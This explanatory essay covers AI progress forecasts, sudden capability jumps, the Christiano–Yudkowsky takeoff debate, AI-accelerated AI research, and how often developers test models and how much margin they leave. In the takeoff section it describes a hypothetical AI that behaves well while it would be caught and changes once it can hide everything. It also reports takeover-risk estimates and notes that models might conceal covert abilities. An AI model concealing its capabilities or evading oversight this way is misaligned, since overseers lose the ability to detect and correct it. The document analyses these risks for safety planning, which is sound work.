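By contrast, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, at first saw slower progress than had seemed possible. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August, as companies expanded reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and concluded that progress had sped up somewhat without any very large jumps. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below what METR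 later found at Anthropic.

In January 2026, the best measured time horizon was about five hours. Within a year, it would have grown to 18 hours at METR's long-run rate, 35 hours at the rate since 2023, and 86 hours at the rate since 2024. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had forecast 24 hours for the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. The forecast was too low because it assumed growth that was too slow, not because any single model had leapt far beyond the faster trend.

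Forecasts for individual tests missed by more. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of results. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. It solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Professional forecasters with strong records in geopolitics were further off than AI researchers, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open questions in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven in September 2026.

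Todd gives two reasons for making inaccurate forecasts. Todd set them about halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, and did not see that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test is about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent. In Epoch AI's formula with α equal to 1, the first rise takes a capability gain of 0.71 and the second 0.81, while a rise from 10 to 12 percent takes only 0.20. Forecasters who read the low scores as near-failure made the same mistake as readers of GPT-3's flat curve.

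Some forecasts were too slow, but Todd judges that most people in the comparison correctly predicted little effect on economic output or employment by late 2026.

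## What arithmetic can and cannot show about sudden jumps in AI

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about AI in general from results like GPT-3's. Ganguli and colleagues took the sudden gain in addition as a warning that harmful abilities could appear before anyone expected them. Schaeffer took the mirage experiments as a reason to think that people would anticipate powerful AI. Both conclusions depend on assumptions that tests of addition cannot establish.

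### Two arguments from the same sums

The case for gradual progress runs as follows.

- Accuracy on single digits improved steadily while the score on whole sums stayed near zero.
- Every model's accuracy ran out once the numbers were long enough.
- Other skills improve in the same way as arithmetic.
- So large surprises are unlikely.

The case for jumps starts from the exact-match score.

- Between two sizes of GPT-3, accuracy on three-digit sums leapt from 8 to 80 percent without warning.
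- Many dangerous tasks are all-or-nothing too, since an attack that fails at the last step achieves nothing.
- So dangerous abilities may also appear in a leap.

GPT-3's implied per-digit accuracy in arithmetic rose unevenly, so progress was less steady than assumed in these arguments. There was also more warning of the jump, because the smaller models' correct answers, though few, were already becoming more common.

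Models' arithmetic performance does have ceilings, but newer models and code tools have kept raising them. Addition also has a natural end point, because no answer can be better than the correct one. Research and hacking have no obvious end point, so a plateau in arithmetic is no reason to expect one in those fields.

Some dangers are closer to all-or-nothing than others. A model that writes slightly more convincing scam messages probably does slightly more damage. An attempt to seize control of a government is much more like arithmetic scored by exact match, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Even then, the chance of success jumps only if accuracy on each step improves quickly. The argument for jumps therefore shows that they are possible, but not how likely they are.

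The argument for gradual progress is also incomplete, because steady improvement gives warning only if someone measures it and knows what level would be dangerous.

### How far other skills resemble addition

Some other skills have similar curves. Ganguli and colleagues cite DeepMind's Gopher on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score 25 percent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 percent, and the version with 280 billion scored 60 percent. In a series of Google models, the share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent when the model roughly doubled in size, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. But most of the other tasks in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper improved fairly evenly, so a sharp rise is one common pattern among several.

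Arithmetic is also unusually easy to study, because a tester can generate any number of new sums and check every digit of every answer. Some abilities are much harder to test. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, concerns AI that could replace the few world-class specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Nobody can safely check that ability by carrying out the whole task, so evaluators have to rely on substitute tasks and expert judgment.

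The steps of addition are nearly uniform, so one number, p, describes progress reasonably well. Most real projects mix different kinds of work. Suppose a task has four stages, and a model succeeds at three of them 90 percent of the time but at the fourth only 2 percent of the time. It completes 1.5 percent of its attempts. If a new training method raises the weak stage to 80 percent, the model completes 58 percent, although nothing else has improved. To predict this jump, a forecaster would have needed to know which stage was limiting the model's success rate.

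The number of digits is also a good measure of difficulty, so a tester can give a model problems ranging from trivial to hopeless and see how far it gets. For general work, the nearest equivalent is METR's measure, the time a person needs to complete a task, but it is much rougher. There is no agreed measure of difficulty for persuading officials or running a secret operation.

These differences make arithmetic close to a best case for early warning. If testers could miss early progress in arithmetic, they can miss it in other skills too. The differences also make arithmetic a poor guide to how fast other skills will improve, partly because developers can use automatic checks to train a skill as well as to measure it. Skills without such checks may improve more slowly.

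### Problems that are either solved or open

Mathematical research combines steady improvement with all-or-nothing results. An open problem stays open until someone has a complete proof. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps, a model gets each one right with the same probability, and a program can check the finished proof. A developer can then let the model try many times and discard the proofs that fail the check.

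| Accuracy per step | Proof succeeds in one attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 97% | 0.2% | 20% |
| 98% | 1.8% | 83% |
| 99% | 13% | nearly 100% |

Raising accuracy per step by three percentage points turns a problem that the developer has almost no chance of solving into one that it will probably solve. Real attempts share mistakes, and a proof may depend on an idea that the model never produces, so the success rate could rise less regularly than in this calculation. But the calculation shows why a Millennium Prize problem could stay open through years of steady progress and then be solved by an OpenAI system in September 2026.

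The total number of solved open problems can rise smoothly even though each solution is sudden, because the problems vary in difficulty and improving models should solve the easier ones first. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano pointed in November to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month. That many results suggest a broad gain in ability rather than one lucky proof. Part of the surge may also reflect how much effort the companies put into open problems, which can change faster than the models do.

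The ability to retry without penalty also matters for dangerous tasks. A hacker who can attack the same system 100 times unnoticed has a 63 percent chance of getting in, even if each attempt has only a 1 percent chance of success. Someone whose plot would alert the authorities if it failed gets one attempt, and so needs a far more reliable model.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known dispute about jumps in AI predates most of this evidence. Christiano argued for continuous progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who expects superhuman systems to kill everyone, answered the essay point by point in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), and the two then debated directly.

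Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse one would have almost as much effect on economic growth and military power, so the world would already have changed a great deal by the time the strongest systems arrived. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubles within a single year.

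Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that they will matter much. He argues that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work, but nowhere near 10 percent of the human effect on the world. An almost-critical nuclear pile existed only about an hour before the first critical one. In such a pile, each neutron produces on average k neutrons in the next generation. If a million neutrons go through 10,000 generations with k at 0.999, about 45 are left. With k at 1.001, there are about 22 billion. As with exact match on a long sum, a tiny change in a number makes an enormous difference when that number is multiplied by itself many times.

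Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution selected for survival, not usefulness. He expects usefulness to grow more smoothly in AI because engineers will aim at it directly. Yudkowsky replies that the human case still proves that a small change in a mind's design can bring a wide range of abilities at once. Experiments on small networks do little to settle this, because the skills that formed abruptly during training were narrow, such as copying a string of tokens.

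Yudkowsky also describes a threshold at which an AI's incentives would change. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would expect to be caught, so it would have a reason to behave well and wait. That reason would disappear once it could hide everything, so its behaviour would change all at once even if its ability to conceal had grown gradually. Addition has no counterpart to this threshold, because a model that adds badly has nothing to gain by waiting.

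Christiano thinks the size of a jump depends on when people build the first version of a technology. If they build it while it is still nearly useless, it becomes important gradually. In 2021 he expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, to greatly speed up programming well before anything more drastic happened. Yudkowsky expected various jumps after Codex. Progress since then looks more like what Christiano described. The length of programming tasks that models can complete has grown steeply, but without a jump equal to even a few years of progress at the earlier rate. Economic effects have been closer to what Yudkowsky expected. He thought regulation and slow adoption would keep world output on trend however capable the models became, and by late 2026 the effect on output was still small.

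Christiano and Yudkowsky also made one formal prediction, recorded in Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Christiano gave less than an 8 percent chance that an AI would be good enough to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16 percent. OpenAI announced a gold-level result in 2025, which commenters treated as a win, or nearly one, for Yudkowsky. Christiano had counted a gold as one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, because it would double the odds in his favour, and no gold as about an eighth of a bit for himself. The result is modest evidence about the speed of AI progress and weaker evidence about sudden jumps. A medal is itself an all-or-nothing score, and Christiano had noted that a lucky set of problems in any of four years could decide the outcome.

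Both men's views were less absolute than the dispute can make them seem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Continuous progress can be very fast

AI progress can be continuous and still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. In researcher Tom Davidson's model, which the article discusses, AI progresses without a break but takes only about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

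Christiano's own forecasts support the same point. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but makes these forecasts as a private citizen. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened a lecture series in Toronto in November by describing a high risk of AI takeover within three years, by which he meant that AI systems would be pursuing their own goals and people could no longer stop them. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

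Such a short timescale is hard to reconcile with Christiano's old prediction about the economy. World output would have to grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years, and it is growing far more slowly, so superintelligence in 2027 would leave little time for such a doubling to come first. In 2021, he accepted that an upheaval on that scale as early as 2025 would prove the prediction wrong. Capability could therefore grow continuously, as he expected, without giving society the years of adjustment that his prediction seemed to imply.

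### When AI speeds up AI research

Arithmetic cannot illustrate what many researchers now consider the most likely route to very fast progress, in which AI speeds up AI research, because a model's skill at addition does not help anyone build the next model sooner. Christiano described this route to Yudkowsky in 2021. In his description, AI at some point doubles the speed of the whole field. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. Those intervals add up to only a year, although no single step is a jump.

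Whether the intervals really shrink depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, analyse the case where AI does all the research and the supply of computer chips stays fixed. Let r be the number of times software doubles in quality whenever total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But better software also means more or better automated researchers on the same chips. If twice as much research gets done each month, every doubling takes

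2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of fifth doubling | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 59 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 2.4 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 17 months |

Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when it is below. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile has a similar threshold, but in AI, crossing it would change little at first. Five doublings take 32 months if r is 0.95 and 28 months if r is 1.05. A pile changes suddenly because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second, whereas a generation of AI models has so far taken months. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about the length of this interval. Yudkowsky thought that a month, or even an hour, might separate an AI that was mediocre at improving itself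 from one that was great at it.

Eth and Davidson estimate that software has been improving faster than the number of researchers has grown, which suggests that r is above 1. The main objection is that researchers also had more and more computing power for experiments in those years, which may account for some of the progress. If so, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon be waiting for experiments to finish. Training each new generation of models could also take months, however clever the researchers are. Eth and Davidson agree that both bottlenecks would slow progress, but note that better algorithms have reduced the computing power and time that experiments and training runs need, and might continue to do so.

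By November 2026 there was some evidence that the feedback had begun. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took METR's assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that even their most aggressive earlier forecast had given this less than a 4 percent chance. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

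Several simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. Their median date was February 2027, which moved later when the group also required the speed-up to be only 1.2 in May 2026.

The methods' agreement means less than it may seem to, because they draw on overlapping evidence, much of it from one company. METR would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. A filter that keeps fewer than one simulation in 25 relies on the part of the model that the model's makers had thought least plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He notes that small differences in acceleration can shift such dates a great deal, and recommends plans that would work whether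 or not one arrives that soon.

### How often to test, and how much margin to leave

Testers can estimate how much warning they would get. Suppose a dangerous task consists of many steps, a model is equally likely to fail at each, and its horizon length doubles every four months, close to METR's estimate for time horizons since 2023. The table shows how long the success rate takes to reach 50 percent after it first becomes large enough to detect.

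| Lowest detectable success rate | Attempts needed | Warning, doubling every 4 months | Warning, doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 30 | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| 1% | about 300 | 11 months | 5.5 months |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 13 months | 6.6 months |

A tester who can detect a 1 percent success rate and tests every three months would get at least three results before the model succeeds half the time. If progress is twice as fast, the same schedule guarantees only one. Using ten times as many attempts adds just a few months of warning, so it may be more useful to test the separate stages of a task, where partial progress is visible much earlier. Testing at regular intervals could also miss the warning period entirely, because a single large increase in model size, like the last one in the GPT-3 series, could span all of it. Developers can reduce that risk by testing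 during training as well as before release.

The margin below a danger threshold has to cover the time until the next test plus the time needed to prepare safeguards. Christiano told Patel that fixing the leading companies' security would take months, possibly six to twelve. With tests every three months and six months of preparation, a developer needs room for nine months of growth. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows 4.8-fold in nine months. If better prompts might double it again, the developer should act when the measured horizon is about a tenth of the dangerous length. If progress speeds up to a two-month doubling time, it should act at about a forty-fifth, so a margin that was adequate when a company wrote its policy can become far too small.

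The allowance for prompts covers the chance that a user will find a better one after testing. Better prompts and code tools can raise scores so much that developers should test with the best ones they know. Users also find abilities that nobody thought to test. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players learned to make it discuss any subject they liked. Stronger models may also hide what they can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its assessment that models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale.

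Anthropic's policy has become less specific about margins. Under a 2025 version, the company could release a model with its existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the next capability threshold. The version in force since July 2026 instead calls for developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is reasonable when skills are hard to predict, but outsiders cannot easily tell in advance whether the company is leaving a large enough margin.

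For AI research, Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. It measures the doubling against the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. METR's central estimate for October would roughly meet the second condition, though the lower part of its range would not. A company that waits until it observes a doubling has no margin left, so it matters a great deal how early it is willing to act on a doubling it expects. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible".

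The company has also changed what it promises to do at a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. It now separates its own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This kind of pause does not by itself stop a company from using unreleased models in its own research, where AI would speed up the development of its successors.
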